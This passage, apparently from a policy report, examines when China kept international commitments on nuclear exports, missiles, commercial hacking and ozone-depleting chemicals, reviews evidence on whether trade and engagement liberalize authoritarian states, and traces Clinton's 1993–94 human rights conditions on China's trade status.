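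Medeiros and Johnston disagree about what moves Chinese policy, but they are largely explaining different decisions. Medeiros's best evidence comes from private bargains with Washington over sales to particular customers, while Johnston's comes from public treaties that were embarrassing to stay out of. Both discuss the community of Chinese arms control specialists that developed over the same two decades. Medeiros argues that contact with Americans helped build this community, which then made China better at carrying out its pledges. Johnston asks whether such contact changed the specialists' beliefs.

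The record can't fully settle the dispute. Medeiros acknowledges that several causes probably operated at once, that the best evidence on the negotiations is classified, and that officials' interviews may be self-serving. *Contesting within order*, a later article on the same question, argues that China has learned how to use international institutions and has accepted pluralist global norms, which are mostly rules for coexistence between states. China has only partly accepted the more demanding liberal norms, such as those on human rights. This pattern is more consistent with a government concerned about its standing than with one whose views have changed.

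### Missile exports

Missile sales turned out differently. The United States imposed sanctions over Chinese missile transfers to Pakistan in 1991 and 1993, and each time lifted them after China promised to follow the Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal agreement among supplier states. In November 2000 China promised more broadly not to help other countries build missiles that could carry nuclear weapons. Medeiros thinks China would probably have made none of these promises without American pressure. Chinese sales did shrink, from whole missiles in the late 1980s to parts and know-how that also had civilian uses. But when Medeiros finished his thesis in 2002, these parts and know-how were still substantially advancing the Pakistani and Iranian missile programs.

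Several things probably made China's missile exports harder to stop than its reactor exports. No treaty bans selling missiles, so China risked less of its reputation by continuing. No international inspectors follow a missile part to its buyer, which left Washington relying on intelligence that Beijing could deny. Medeiros also found that Chinese officials regarded some of their pledges as political favors, tied to the state of relations with the United States. American plans for missile defense, including possible cooperation with Taiwan, then gave Beijing a reason to go back on some of those pledges.

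### The 2015 agreement on commercial hacking

By 2013 investigators had traced years of theft from Western companies to units of the Chinese military. Washington asked China to stop stealing companies' secrets and passing them to Chinese competitors, but not to stop spying altogether, since the United States spied on China too. The Diplomat's *Did the Obama-Xi Cyber Agreement Work?* (2018) calls the distinction between the two kinds of spying a fine one and points to the Cold War, when American technological espionage mostly aimed to understand Soviet weapons, which were seldom worth copying.

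The United States put pressure on China before the agreement. In May 2014 the Justice Department indicted five Chinese officers, the first time the United States had charged another government's personnel with commercial hacking. In April 2015 Obama authorized sanctions on foreign hackers. That September, a week before Xi Jinping's state visit, Obama told business leaders that he was preparing measures that would put "significant strains" on the relationship.

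On September 25 the two presidents announced a deal. According to the White House's *FACT SHEET* (2015), neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" to give its companies a competitive advantage. Both would answer requests for help in investigating attacks from their territory. Senior officials would meet twice a year to review how promptly and how well each side had answered, and a hotline would be set up for disputes. The text contained no penalty for a breach and no way to check whether either government was keeping its promise on theft.

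Checking therefore fell largely to private security firms. FireEye, which sold network protection, could see break-ins among its customers. It attributed them to Chinese groups from clues such as language settings in the malware, the hackers' working hours, tools they had used before and their choice of targets. FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) reported 262 successful intrusions by 72 suspected China-based groups since early 2013, 182 of them in the United States.

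The monthly figures fell steeply, but mostly before the presidents met. MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks* gives a peak of just over 70 in September 2013 and about 10 by the start of September 2015. FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016) puts the number still above 70 in April 2014 and below five in May 2016. On these figures, roughly nine-tenths of the decline came before the agreement. Daniel McWhorter, a FireEye vice president, told MIT Technology Review that China could accept the deal because it "had already changed direction".

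American policy may still have contributed to the decline, which began in mid-2014, soon after the indictments. That timing is evidence against the agreement as the cause, but it is consistent with the threats having worked. It is equally consistent with a domestic cause, because Xi was centralizing control of military hacking and cracking down on officials who used state resources for private gain. FireEye lists these reforms, public exposure and American pressure together as causes, and its data cannot separate their effects.

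Fewer detected intrusions could also mean that hackers were hiding them better, though other evidence makes this a little less likely. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) testified in April 2016 that Chinese hacking had declined, and The Diplomat reads a later American counterintelligence report as implying that the agreement may have limited the kind of theft it covered. So the drop was probably real, although 13 groups still broke into corporate networks in the nine months after the deal. In one case hackers gathered files on navigation software, which has both military and commercial uses. Whether a theft broke the pledge depended on its intent, and investigators who see a file leave a company's network usually cannot see who receives it.

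The restraint did not last. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior NSA official, said that China was "well beyond the bounds" of the agreement (The Washington Times, 2018). Adam Segal (2018), a cyber policy specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, described a downturn after the deal, followed by evidence that Beijing had adapted its methods. By then the two countries were in a trade war. The threat of damage to the relationship had helped produce the agreement, and that threat was weaker once the relationship was already damaged.

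### Protecting the ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 commits governments to phase out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and related chemicals, which destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. These chemicals were common in refrigerators, foams and fire extinguishers. China was on its way to becoming the world's largest producer of them, so the treaty could succeed only if China gave up an industry it had just built.

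Zhao and Ortolano, in *The Chinese Government's Role in Implementing Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, used interviews with officials to reconstruct how Beijing decided to join the Montreal Protocol. The planning commission and the chemicals ministry opposed joining because they feared for growth and for their new factories. The ministry in charge of refrigerator makers favored it. The protocol bans trade between members and nonmembers in ozone-depleting chemicals and products containing them, so Chinese refrigerators would lose export markets if China stayed out. The ministries agreed to stay out until rich countries paid. China and India lobbied for a fund, the parties created one in 1990, and China ratified the amended treaty in June 1991.

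China missed the targets it had set itself for 1996, even though the Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund was paying for conversions away from ozone-depleting chemicals, one project at a time. The fund then began to finance whole industries and released each year's money only if the industry had met that year's target. Zhao (2002), in *The Multilateral Fund and China's Compliance with the Montreal Protocol*, found that this closed major loopholes and was far more effective. China met its 1999 deadline to freeze CFCs and froze halons, the fire-extinguishing chemicals, ahead of the 2002 deadline. Zhao advised donors to continue paying only on evidence of compliance.

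The worst known breach came after the complete ban on CFCs took effect in 2010. In 2018 American government scientists reported that CFC-11, used to make insulating foam, was disappearing from the atmosphere more slowly than it should have been, which meant someone was making it again. Monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan traced about half of the increase to eastern China, according to the University of Bristol, whose scientists took part in the work. Undercover investigators from the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, found 18 companies using the chemical in 10 provinces. In *China's first prosecution for rogue ozone killer gases*, the agency estimated illegal production at roughly 40,000 to 70,000 tonnes a year.

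China gave the other parties its own account in UNEP's *Report of China on progress made in the monitoring and management system* (2019). Officials had demolished three hidden production sites, one of them behind a seafood-processing workshop. They had also inspected 1,172 companies, fined six, and begun to monitor supplies of the main raw material. They found about 43 tons of finished CFC-11 at the three sites, a tiny fraction of what the atmospheric measurements implied, and Beijing never explained the difference. But by 2019 emissions from eastern China had fallen by around 10,000 tonnes a year, to their pre-2013 level, and according to the Bristol account the enforcement probably contributed to the drop.

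Exposure through air samples ended the first problem but has so far not ended a related one. Since 2020, an amendment to the protocol has required members to destroy, as far as possible, HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that factories produce as a by-product of making a refrigerant. *Emissions of HFC-23 do not reflect commitments made under the Kigali Amendment* estimates from air samples that global emissions in 2023 were about five times what governments had reported for 2021. Emissions from eastern China, the largest producer of the refrigerant, were also substantially above the reported figures for 2020 to 2022. The *SAP Report on HFC-23*, by the treaty's own Scientific Assessment Panel, found that the global gap persisted in 2023 and that other known sources could not account for it.

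### The critics' case

Some critics discount the successes because they think China keeps its word only when that suits it. Force Distance Times' *Cooperate or Compete?* (2024), an essay by the analysts Emily de la Bruyère and Nathan Picarsic, warns on these grounds against working with China on AI safety. Its example from security policy is North Korea, whose weapons programs have been under United Nations sanctions that China has voted for since 2006. China has always insisted that it enforces them, but in 2022 the G7, the European Union and three other countries asked it, without success, to stop helping sanctioned petroleum products reach North Korea.

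This is a serious example, and the problem was enforcement rather than monitoring. A panel of UN experts documented illicit oil deliveries to North Korea for years, until Russia vetoed the panel's renewal in 2024 while China abstained. But enforcement depended on Chinese ports and patrols, and Beijing has generally seemed to fear North Korea's collapse more than its weapons. China could also veto any attempt by the Security Council, which had imposed the sanctions, to punish it for ignoring them.

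De la Bruyère and Picarsic also cite Westinghouse, the American reactor builder. China chose the company's design in a 2006 cooperation agreement, and over the next decade entities tied to the Chinese government stole technical data from the company. By 2020 China had a state-owned competitor. The case is directly relevant to any joint project that gives Chinese partners access to valuable technology, but less relevant to promises to refrain from something, such as the nuclear pledge on Iran. De la Bruyère and Picarsic's broader claim, that cooperation with Beijing has "consistently" failed, is hard to reconcile with that pledge or with the 1999 freeze on CFCs.

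In *The False Case for Cooperation With China*, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, argues that when Beijing sees that Washington wants cooperation, it uses this as leverage and expects the United States to go easy on trade and technology disputes. The foundation asks why China wouldn't be the one offering concessions if an issue mattered to it. The ozone negotiations partly support this argument. China knew that the treaty needed its participation and made the other countries pay for it. It then largely delivered what they had paid for, which suggests that concessions are tolerable if each one depends on results.

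### The promises that lasted

| Commitment | How outsiders could check | What China stood to gain or lose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on nuclear exports; no nuclear work with Iran | International inspectors, intelligence | Reactor technology, ties with Washington | Exports few and safeguarded by the early 2000s |
| Limits on missile exports | Intelligence only | Sanctions, ties with Washington | Sales narrowed but continued |
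| No commercial hacking | Security firms, intelligence | Indictments, sanctions | Fell, then resumed |
| Phaseout of CFCs | Air sampling | Yearly aid, export markets | Kept, with one large breach later reversed |
| Destruction of HFC-23 | Air sampling | Mainly reputation | Large gap remains |
| Oil sanctions on North Korea | UN experts, ship tracking | Little | Not kept |

China made lasting changes on two commitments, nuclear exports and CFCs. Each time, it had promised something specific, and outsiders could see whether it kept its promise without relying on Beijing's word. China also had something to lose every year, either an annual payment or a working relationship with Washington. Neither promise affected the Party's rule or the survival of an ally. In both cases, some Chinese officials had their own reasons to want compliance. The ministry responsible for refrigerators wanted export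 markets, and arms control specialists had built careers on the treaties.

Checking compliance was not enough by itself, as the oil deliveries and HFC-23 show. Threats were not enough either, since they reduced the missile trade without ending it. The hacking agreement had both a specific promise and a serious threat behind it, but the threat had already had most of its effect by the time the presidents met, and nothing replaced it.

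These cases are also among the best documented, and researchers can document compliance only where they can measure it. China may have kept or broken other promises without researchers noticing. Two lasting changes in about forty years of negotiation, one of them interrupted by a large breach, are too few to show which of these conditions a new agreement needs.

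## What happened when other authoritarian states were engaged?

Other countries' experience gives some idea of whether China was an exception. Economists have compared well over a hundred countries, and historians have studied several cases in which Western governments traded or negotiated with an authoritarian state partly to change it.

Comparing countries is hard because trade and democracy affect each other. Democracies tend to lower their trade barriers, and some third factor, such as reliable courts, may encourage both trade and democracy. A simple correlation cannot show that trade made countries freer. Researchers have tried several methods to address this problem, and they disagree partly because their methods differ.

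### Countries that trade because of where they are

*The Impact of International Trade on Democracy* (López-Córdova and Meissner, 2008) estimates how much each country would trade given only its geography and size, and calls this natural openness. Belgium, for example, trades heavily partly because it is small and close to rich neighbors, while New Zealand is far from almost every other country. A country's politics don't change its location, so if naturally open countries are also more democratic, politics is unlikely to have caused the trade.

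They found that openness to trade favored democracy over the long run, in three samples spanning 130 years. The estimated effect is very large for the period after the Second World War. If trade rose by one standard deviation (roughly how far a typical country is from the average), countries such as Indonesia, Russia and Venezuela could eventually become as democratic as the United States, Britain or France.

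López-Córdova and Meissner add that trade seems to promote democracy only in countries with enough capital per worker. They think this is because trade in those countries enriches the middle class, which supporters of trade with China also expected it to do there. In an earlier working paper, *The Globalization of Trade and Democracy, 1870-2000* (2005), they noted that countries that export oil and other commodities do not seem to become more democratic by exporting more of them. That makes Russia and Venezuela odd choices to illustrate the effect, since both mainly export oil and gas.

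The method also has a weakness, because geography can affect politics in ways other than trade. A country next to Western Europe trades more because of its position, but it also gets Western television, tourists and perhaps an invitation to join the European Union.

### Following each country over time

Another approach is to compare a country with its own past. *Income and Democracy* (Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues, 2008) used this approach to test whether wealth leads to democracy, and reported the finding that Rowen cited but set aside. The paper illustrates the approach with the United States and Colombia. The United States is richer and more democratic than Colombia, but the reasons may lie centuries back. A better test of the theory is whether Colombia becomes more democratic as it becomes richer.

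Leaving out some additional controls, their equation is:

democracy(i,t) = α × democracy(i,t−1) + γ × income(i,t−1) + μ(t) + δ(i) + error

Here i is the country, t is the period and income is in logarithms. The effect of income is γ, and μ(t) captures whatever affected all countries in that period, such as the end of the Cold War. The important term is δ(i), the country's "fixed effect", which absorbs everything about the country that doesn't change over time, including its colonial history.

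Acemoglu and colleagues applied this to 150 countries at five-year intervals from 1960 to 2000, using Freedom House's political rights ratings rescaled to run from zero to one. Without the fixed effects, γ was 0.072, so a 10 percent rise in income went with a rise in the democracy score of about 0.007 after five years and about 0.024 in the long run. Both increases are small compared with the 0.5 gap between the United States and Colombia. With the fixed effects, γ fell to 0.010, with a standard error of 0.035, so it was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

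Acemoglu and colleagues also found no positive effect when they allowed more time for prosperity to work, using intervals of ten or twenty years. Twenty years is about the lag Rowen relied on. Over the past five hundred years, the countries that grew more did also become more democratic, but Acemoglu and colleagues attribute this to early events such as colonization, not to income itself.

Not everyone accepts the result. *Income and Democracy. A Comment on Acemoglu, Johnson, Robinson, and Yared (2008)*, a Kiel Institute working paper, argues that this method must produce insignificant income effects and that a small change to it reveals a strong effect. In *Income, Democracy, and Critical Junctures* (2012), Cervellati, Jung and colleagues tested whether a single average hides differences between countries and found that income had different effects in former colonies than elsewhere. The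 dispute remains open, but Rowen's forecast needed income to be a fairly dependable cause of democracy, and it is hard to draw that conclusion from any of these results.

### Does opening the economy come first?

*Economic and Political Liberalizations* (Giavazzi and Tabellini, 2005) looks at changes in policy instead of income. It covers about 140 countries between 1960 and 2000 and dates the year each opened its economy. A country counted as open if it had moderate tariffs and few other import barriers, no socialist economic system, no state monopoly over its main exports, and a black-market exchange rate close to the official one. The paper uses a method called difference-in-differences, which compares the change in countries that opened with the change over the same years in countries that did not. This removes the effects of permanent differences between countries and of any worldwide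 trend.

Opening the economy added about one percentage point to annual growth but had no measurable effect on democracy. On Polity2, a widely used democracy score that runs from −10 to 10, the estimated effect was −0.16, well within the margin of error. Countries that opened their economies already had higher scores in the years before opening, and their scores did not rise further afterward. Of the countries that made both changes, 22 became democratic first and nine opened their economies first.

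Giavazzi and Tabellini also found that countries that opened their economies first and democratized later did better economically than those that did the reverse. In their basic estimate, opening raised annual growth by 2.2 percentage points in countries that were still autocracies, but by only 0.3 points in countries that had already become democracies. They suspect that a dictator who decides to open the economy can override the industries that want protection. People sometimes cite this study in support of trading first and waiting for democracy. The findings show that a country that eventually makes both changes may gain economically from opening first, but they don't show whether an autocracy that opens will ever democratize.

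### Trade with democracies in particular

Tabellini and Magistretti (2023), in *Economic Integration and the Transmission of Democracy*, tested whether the political effect of trade depends on whether a country's partners are democracies or autocracies. (Marco Tabellini is not the Guido Tabellini who studied the order of reforms.) A ship from Japan to France travels much farther than a plane, whereas the sea and air routes from Japan to China are about equally long. When jets made air freight cheaper, trade between Japan and France could therefore be expected to grow more than trade between Japan and China, regardless of politics in those countries. Tabellini and Magistretti calculated how much extra trade each country could expect from this alone, separately for democratic and autocratic partners. They then checked whether the extra trade predicted political change in 116 countries between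 1960 and 2015.

Trade with democracies made countries more democratic, but trade with autocracies had no clear effect. An 80 percent increase in trade with democracies over five years raised a country's Polity2 democracy score by about 4 points, roughly the gap between Malaysia and Canada in 2010. The gains came from countries that started out as autocracies. In surveys of about 224,000 people in 74 countries, those who were between 16 and 24 when their country traded more with democracies later viewed democracy more favorably.

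This is some of the best evidence that trade can promote liberalization, but it does not support Clinton's account of how that would happen. Tabellini and Magistretti found little sign that the effect came from economic growth, education or a stronger middle class. They found an effect from imports from democracies but not from exports to them. The effect was stronger when the democratic partners were growing fast, spent more on public goods and were culturally close. They interpret this to mean that people who see what a successful democracy produces come to think better of its political system. China's boom relied heavily on exports, which this evidence suggests would have done little to liberalize the country.

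The estimates need some caution, partly because they are about ten times as large as the plain correlations in the same data. Tabellini and Magistretti think this is because air freight made the most difference to poorer and less democratic countries, which had more room to change. Their method predicts that air freight increased China's trade with democracies only slightly, so their average may not apply there. Democracy scores rose by about 1.7 points within ten years of a country's first large jump in predicted trade, but this estimate was too imprecise to rule out no change.

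### Why the results differ

The studies disagree partly because they compare different things. López-Córdova and Meissner mostly explain why some countries are more democratic than others. Acemoglu and colleagues explain when a given country's level of democracy changes, and they look at income, which can rise for many reasons besides trade. Trade could also help democracy through something other than income.

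But the other two studies do conflict. Democracies accounted for almost 80 percent of trade in Tabellini and Magistretti's sample. Most of the countries that Giavazzi and Tabellini counted as opening must therefore have opened mainly to democracies, and their politics did not measurably improve. The studies cover different years and measure different things, since a country can remove its formal trade barriers without trading much more. Neither difference seems enough to explain a gap of 4 points. Tabellini and Magistretti also mention a study by the economists Roberto Rigobon and Dani Rodrik that found a negative relationship between trade and democracy.

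An average near zero can also result from opposite effects in different places. Balcázar and Ch (2022), in *Tariff revenues matter for democratization*, studied 1870 to 1913, when steamships made trade much cheaper and tariffs supplied a large part of many governments' income. On average, the additional tariff revenue had no effect on power sharing. In countries with abundant land, a 1 percent increase in revenue reduced political competition by about a third of a standard deviation. Trade there raised the value of land, enriched the ruling landowners, and made control of customs revenue more worth fighting for. Where capital was abundant, trade weakened the landowners, and the two effects roughly canceled.

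*The Globalization Origins of Autocratic Rise* (Yean, 2025) argues that since 1990 autocracies have gained disproportionately from trade, provided they reformed their economies and engaged with the world market. By Yean's calculation, these "engaged reformers" account for over 90 percent of the economic output of all autocracies. China makes up much of that total, but he finds similar patterns without it. He suggests that weak unions and centralized power, which hold back a closed economy, can make exports more competitive. If he is right, trade may give autocratic rulers more money to resist democracy even as it gives their citizens new reasons to want it.

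### Trade agreements with human rights terms

Unlike these studies, *Trading Human Rights* (2005), by the political scientist Emilie Hafner-Burton, separates trade that carries political conditions from trade that doesn't. Using data on 177 states from 1972 to 2002, she distinguished trade agreements with "hard" human rights standards, under which a government can lose market access or other benefits if it abuses its people, from those with "soft" standards, which only declare that the parties respect human rights. Her measure of repression covered abuses such as torture, political killings and imprisonment.

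Governments that joined agreements with hard standards often became less repressive. Soft standards made no systematic difference, and neither did joining human rights treaties. Hafner-Burton attributes the improvement to coercion, arguing that leaders had not changed their minds about repression but now stood to lose something by it.

The European Union's dealings with Togo show how modest the improvement can be. The EU suspended most aid in 1993 after political violence, and in 2004 Togo's government made 22 commitments on democracy and human rights to get it back. The EU restored full cooperation after parliamentary elections in 2007. The family in power when the dispute began still rules the country. Governments that already intend to reform may also be more willing to sign enforceable terms, in which case the reforms would have happened without the agreement. Even so, the contrast between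 hard and soft terms is fairly strong evidence that contact alone does less than contact with a penalty attached.

### Whether trade prevents war

Kim's summary of the standard case, that trade makes war more expensive, has mixed statistical support. John Oneal and Bruce Russett found that pairs of countries that trade more have fewer military disputes, while Katherine Barbieri found that before the Second World War close economic ties often accompanied more disputes. In *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015), the political scientist Dale Copeland argues that both sides overlook what states expect to happen to their trade. A state that depends on trade has good reason to keep the peace while it expects that trade to continue, but if it expects to lose the trade, it feels vulnerable and may decide to fight while it still can. His best-known example is Japan, which depended on American oil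 and attacked Pearl Harbor about four months after Washington cut off the supply. On this view, current trade figures are a poor guide to the danger of war, and a threat to end trade can increase the danger it is meant to reduce. The argument is hard to test because historians have to infer what leaders expected, often from documents written to justify a decision already made.

### Germany and Russian gas

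West Germany began buying Soviet gas in 1973, under a deal that exchanged it for German steel pipe. The trade survived the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and the missile crises of the early 1980s, and Moscow gained a reputation as a reliable supplier. German hopes grew after the Soviet Union collapsed. In 2008 the foreign minister, Frank-Walter Steinmeier, proposed a "partnership for modernization" in which German technology and legal cooperation would help reform Russia. But Russia was already becoming more authoritarian, and Freedom House had lowered its status from Partly Free to Not Free for 2004.

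Germany became more dependent on Russian gas after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, the engagement policy's most serious failure up to that point. Russia supplied somewhat more than a third of Germany's gas imports at the time of the annexation and about 55 percent by 2021. The EU imposed sanctions on Russian finance, arms and oil technology, but not on gas. In 2015 Gazprom, the Russian state gas company, agreed with European firms to build Nord Stream 2, a second pipeline system under the Baltic Sea, and took over Germany's largest gas storage site.

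In 2021 Gazprom let the storage site run almost empty. Chancellor Olaf Scholz halted approval of Nord Stream 2 on February 22, 2022, and Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine two days later. Over the summer Russia reduced the flow of gas through the older Nord Stream pipeline, and by early September it had stopped the flow completely.

The war was very expensive for Russia's gas business. Pipelines from western Siberia ran to Europe and could not easily be redirected to Asia, and in 2023 Gazprom reported its first annual loss in more than two decades. So the standard theory was right that trade raised the cost of war. President Vladimir Putin was willing to accept that cost, or expected Europe's own dependence to keep it low. Germany's dependence did limit the cost somewhat, because Berlin opposed an immediate embargo on Russian gas in the spring of 2022. Copeland's theory fits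 less easily. Russia had reason to worry about Europe's plans to burn less fossil fuel, but it had also just finished a pipeline designed to sell Europe more gas.

Gas exports were also unlikely to bring political change. The state owned most of Gazprom, and in 2021 oil and gas supplied more than a third of the federal budget. Selling gas created few independent business owners who might have wanted protection from the state, and the payments didn't depend on Russia's conduct. The trade did not make Russia freer or stop it from invading Ukraine, though nobody can say whether a poorer Russia with fewer ties to Europe would have been more or less aggressive.

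### The Helsinki accords

The Soviet Union had long wanted the West to accept Eastern Europe's post-1945 borders. In August 1975, 35 states signed the Helsinki Final Act, which largely did so. In return, the communist governments promised to respect human rights and to allow more contact between people, such as family visits. The act was not legally binding. According to the memoirs of Anatoly Dobrynin, the longtime Soviet ambassador in Washington, the human rights section alarmed some members of the Politburo, and the foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, reassured them that Moscow would still be master in its own house.

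Citizens in the East took the Helsinki Accords more seriously than their governments did. In May 1976 the physicist Yuri Orlov and other dissidents founded a group in Moscow to record violations, and similar groups appeared in other Soviet republics. In January 1977 Czechoslovak dissidents, including Václav Havel, published Charter 77, which listed rights their government had promised but did not respect. The accords also provided for follow-up conferences, where Western diplomats could raise individual cases in front of the governments responsible.

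At first the main result was more prisoners. A Soviet court sentenced Orlov to seven years in a labor camp, and by September 1982, when the Moscow group disbanded, most of its members were in prison or exile. Nonetheless, Daniel C. Thomas argues in *The Helsinki Effect* (2001) that the accords contributed to the end of communist rule. They gave scattered opponents a common language, connected them with supporters abroad, and made repression more damaging to governments that wanted Western trade and credit. The United States, for example, imposed sanctions on Poland after its government declared martial law in 1981, and lifted the last of them in 1987, after Poland had released its political prisoners.

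Other communist states offer less support. Romania also signed the Helsinki accords and received normal American tariffs, subject to yearly renewal. In 1988 its dictator, Nicolae Ceaușescu, gave up the tariffs rather than accept American scrutiny of his human rights record. Albania was the only European state that stayed away from Helsinki, and its communist government fell soon after the others. Mikhail Gorbachev's refusal to use Soviet troops to save allied governments in 1989 explains the timing of the collapses better than the accords do. The accords probably did more to determine who was ready to take over in Prague and Warsaw than to bring down the old governments.

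### Joining the European Union

In 1993 the EU told the formerly communist countries that they could join if they met certain conditions, including stable democracy, the rule of law and protection of minorities. The reward was unusually large. Members gained access to a rich market, subsidies, the right to work elsewhere in the Union, and a vote on its rules.

In *Governance by Conditionality* (2004), the political scientists Frank Schimmelfennig and Ulrich Sedelmeier tried to explain when this worked. Like Nincic, they assume a government weighs the reward against the political damage at home. The conditions also have to be clear, and the government has to believe both the promise of the reward and the threat to withhold it. For the countries seeking membership, they found that incentives usually explained more than officials being persuaded that European rules were right, or copying them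 because they seemed to solve a problem at home.

Slovakia is the standard example. Prime Minister Vladimír Mečiar's government harassed the opposition and ignored court rulings. In 1997 the European Commission judged that Slovakia was the only one of the ten formerly communist applicants to fail the political conditions, and the EU left it out of the first round of negotiations. Mečiar did not give in. His party narrowly finished first in the 1998 election, but the opposition parties won enough seats to form a government. The new government carried out reforms, and Slovakia joined in 2004 alongside neighbors that had started negotiations earlier. The EU's conditions worked largely by giving voters and opposition parties a reason to remove a leader, which was possible only because Slovakia still held competitive elections.

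In Turkey, the promise of EU membership became less believable. The country abolished the peacetime death penalty and expanded minority rights in the early 2000s, when membership seemed possible. After negotiations began in 2005, French and German leaders openly opposed Turkish membership, and a dispute over Cyprus blocked much of the agenda. Reform slowed and later reversed. Domestic politics had a lot to do with that, but the Turkish government also had less to lose by ignoring the EU.

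The EU lost influence over Hungary after admitting it in 2004. After 2010, Prime Minister Viktor Orbán's government weakened the courts and brought much of the media under the control of its allies. The EU could no longer threaten to keep Hungary out, and suspending Hungary's vote required the agreement of every other member. The EU regained some influence only in 2022, when it began to withhold large sums of money.

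### South Korea and Taiwan

South Korea and Taiwan became democracies after opening their economies, as supporters of trade had predicted, but the change was slow. By Giavazzi and Tabellini's dates, it came 29 years after opening in Taiwan and 19 years after in South Korea. Their lists also include autocracies that opened their economies but had not become democracies by 2000, when their data end.

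| Country | Opened its economy | Became a democracy |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 1963 | 1992 |
| South Korea | 1968 | 1987 |
| Indonesia | 1970 | 1999 |
| Chile | 1976 | 1989 |
| Mexico | 1986 | 1994 |
| Jordan | 1965 | Not by 2000 |
| Singapore | 1965 | Not by 2000 |
| Morocco | 1984 | Not by 2000 |
| Tunisia | 1989 | Not by 2000 |

Singapore became richer than South Korea or Taiwan, and the same party has governed it throughout. Indonesia's dictator, Suharto, fell during a financial crisis that wiped out much of the previous years' growth, so his fall doesn't fit the theory that prosperity brings democracy.

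American influence, as well as trade, contributed to reform in the two successes, South Korea and Taiwan, which both depended on the United States for their defense. In June 1987, as huge crowds protested in South Korean cities, President Ronald Reagan urged the country's military ruler, Chun Doo-hwan, not to crush them by force, and Chun's chosen successor soon agreed to a direct presidential election. Taiwan had lost American diplomatic recognition in 1979, and political reform was one way for its leaders to keep support in Congress. Economic growth may well have produced the students and office workers who protested in Seoul, but it does not explain why the army stayed in its barracks in 1987 after killing protesters in the city of Gwangju in 1980.

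### What the successes had in common

Where engagement contributed to freer politics, the authoritarian government usually needed something it could not easily get elsewhere. Slovakia had no substitute for EU membership, and South Korea had none for American troops. Russia also needed European gas customers, but Germany had made itself almost as dependent on Russian gas, so neither side could credibly threaten to end the trade.

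The democracies also had to be able to withhold the benefit. The EU could do this until the day a country joined, and Western creditors could do it with Poland in the 1980s. By contrast, Germany paid for Russian gas on commercial terms whatever happened to Russian elections, and in 2000 the United States gave up its yearly review of tariffs on Chinese goods.

Outside pressure also worked only where people inside the country could use it. Slovak voters could change their government, and Korean protesters could make repression very damaging to theirs. The Moscow dissidents had an international agreement on their side but could do neither, and the state locked them up. Of all the conditions, this one weakens the case for the trade bet most, because it means engagement works best where politics is already partly open. Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier's model implies the same thing, since a ruler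 who would lose power by complying has little reason to do so, whatever the reward.

All three conditions are less certain than they look because of how the cases were selected. Most of the countries the EU offered membership to had already held free elections, so much of the democracy it rewarded existed before the offer. Scholars study Slovakia because its politics changed after outside pressure, and they study Germany's policy toward Russia because it ended in a war. Cases in which a government traded for decades and little happened get less attention, although the table suggests they are common.

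Most of the successes also fall between 1985 and 2004, when Soviet power was collapsing and the United States had no serious rival. A government in Bratislava or Seoul that displeased the West then had few other places to turn, but a government today can turn to China. All of these countries were small or medium-sized. The one great power that liberalized in those years was the Soviet Union, which traded relatively little with the West and whose leader had concluded that the system was failing. Within two decades, most of the new freedoms in Russia were gone.

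## Why was the trade bet not revised when its tests failed?

Supporters of the trade-for-liberalization bet seldom wrote down what would count as failure. The best-documented exception is President Clinton's May 1993 order, which set human rights conditions for China and a date for judging compliance. A year later, he found that China had not met the conditions, but he renewed its trade status anyway and abandoned the test.

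### The conditions of 1993

Under a 1974 law, the president had to renew China's normal tariff treatment every year, and the law's only condition concerned freedom to emigrate. After the Tiananmen killings, many members of Congress wanted to add more conditions. Congress twice passed bills making renewal depend on human rights and other matters, and President Bush vetoed both in 1992 (Dumbaugh, *China's Most-Favored-Nation (MFN) Status*, 1998). The House voted to override him each time, but the Senate fell six votes short in March and seven short in October.

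Clinton had backed the second bill as a candidate. As president he issued *Executive Order 12850* instead. It gave his secretary of state, Warren Christopher, until June 3, 1994, to recommend for or against renewal. Christopher could not recommend renewal unless it would substantially promote freedom of emigration and China was complying with a 1992 agreement on goods made by prisoners. He also had to determine whether China had made "overall, significant progress" in five areas:

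- taking steps to begin adhering to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights
- releasing, or accounting for, people imprisoned for peacefully expressing political or religious beliefs
- treating prisoners humanely, for example by letting humanitarian organizations into prisons
- protecting Tibet's religious and cultural heritage
- permitting foreign radio and television broadcasts into China

The order was far more specific than most engagement policy, but it did not define "significant" or attach any consequence to failure in the five areas. In a statement the same day, Clinton said that renewal of China's status the next year would "depend upon whether China makes significant progress" on human rights (*Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, 1993). According to Dumbaugh, losing normal status would have raised the average tariff on Chinese goods from about 7.5 percent to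 about 45 percent, and the order offered no intermediate penalty.

Nancy Pelosi and George Mitchell had introduced new bills, but they welcomed the order, and neither bill reached a vote. Congress, which had come within a few votes of writing a test into law, accepted one that the president could cancel on his own.

### The finding and the renewal

By September 1993 officials worried that Clinton would be unable to justify renewal, and he approved a new approach with more high-level contact. In February 1994 the State Department reported "limited progress" on human rights. Tim Wirth, a senior official there, told Congress that this did not amount to significant progress.

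Clinton announced at *The President's News Conference* on May 26, 1994, that he would renew China's trade status and end the link between trade and human rights. He agreed with Christopher that China had not made significant overall progress in all the areas. China had resolved every outstanding emigration case, agreed on a procedure for disputes over prison labor, and released some prominent dissidents. But it was still arresting people for peacefully voicing their opinions and repressing Tibetan religion and culture. Clinton kept the Tiananmen sanctions, banned imports of Chinese guns and ammunition, and promised more broadcasting into China, more support for human rights groups, and a voluntary code for American companies.

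He argued that the threat had achieved what it could, and that no great nation likes to appear to improve only because a foreign power is pressing it. No other country had joined the United States in the threat. China had a veto in the UN Security Council and influence over North Korea's nuclear program, and it bought more than $8 billion of American exports a year.

These are serious reasons, but most of them applied just as much when Clinton signed the order. The main change outside China that he pointed to was the growing crisis over North Korea. But his national security adviser, Tony Lake, told reporters that China had been making its decisions on Korea in its own interest and that these had "not been a function of our relationship with China".

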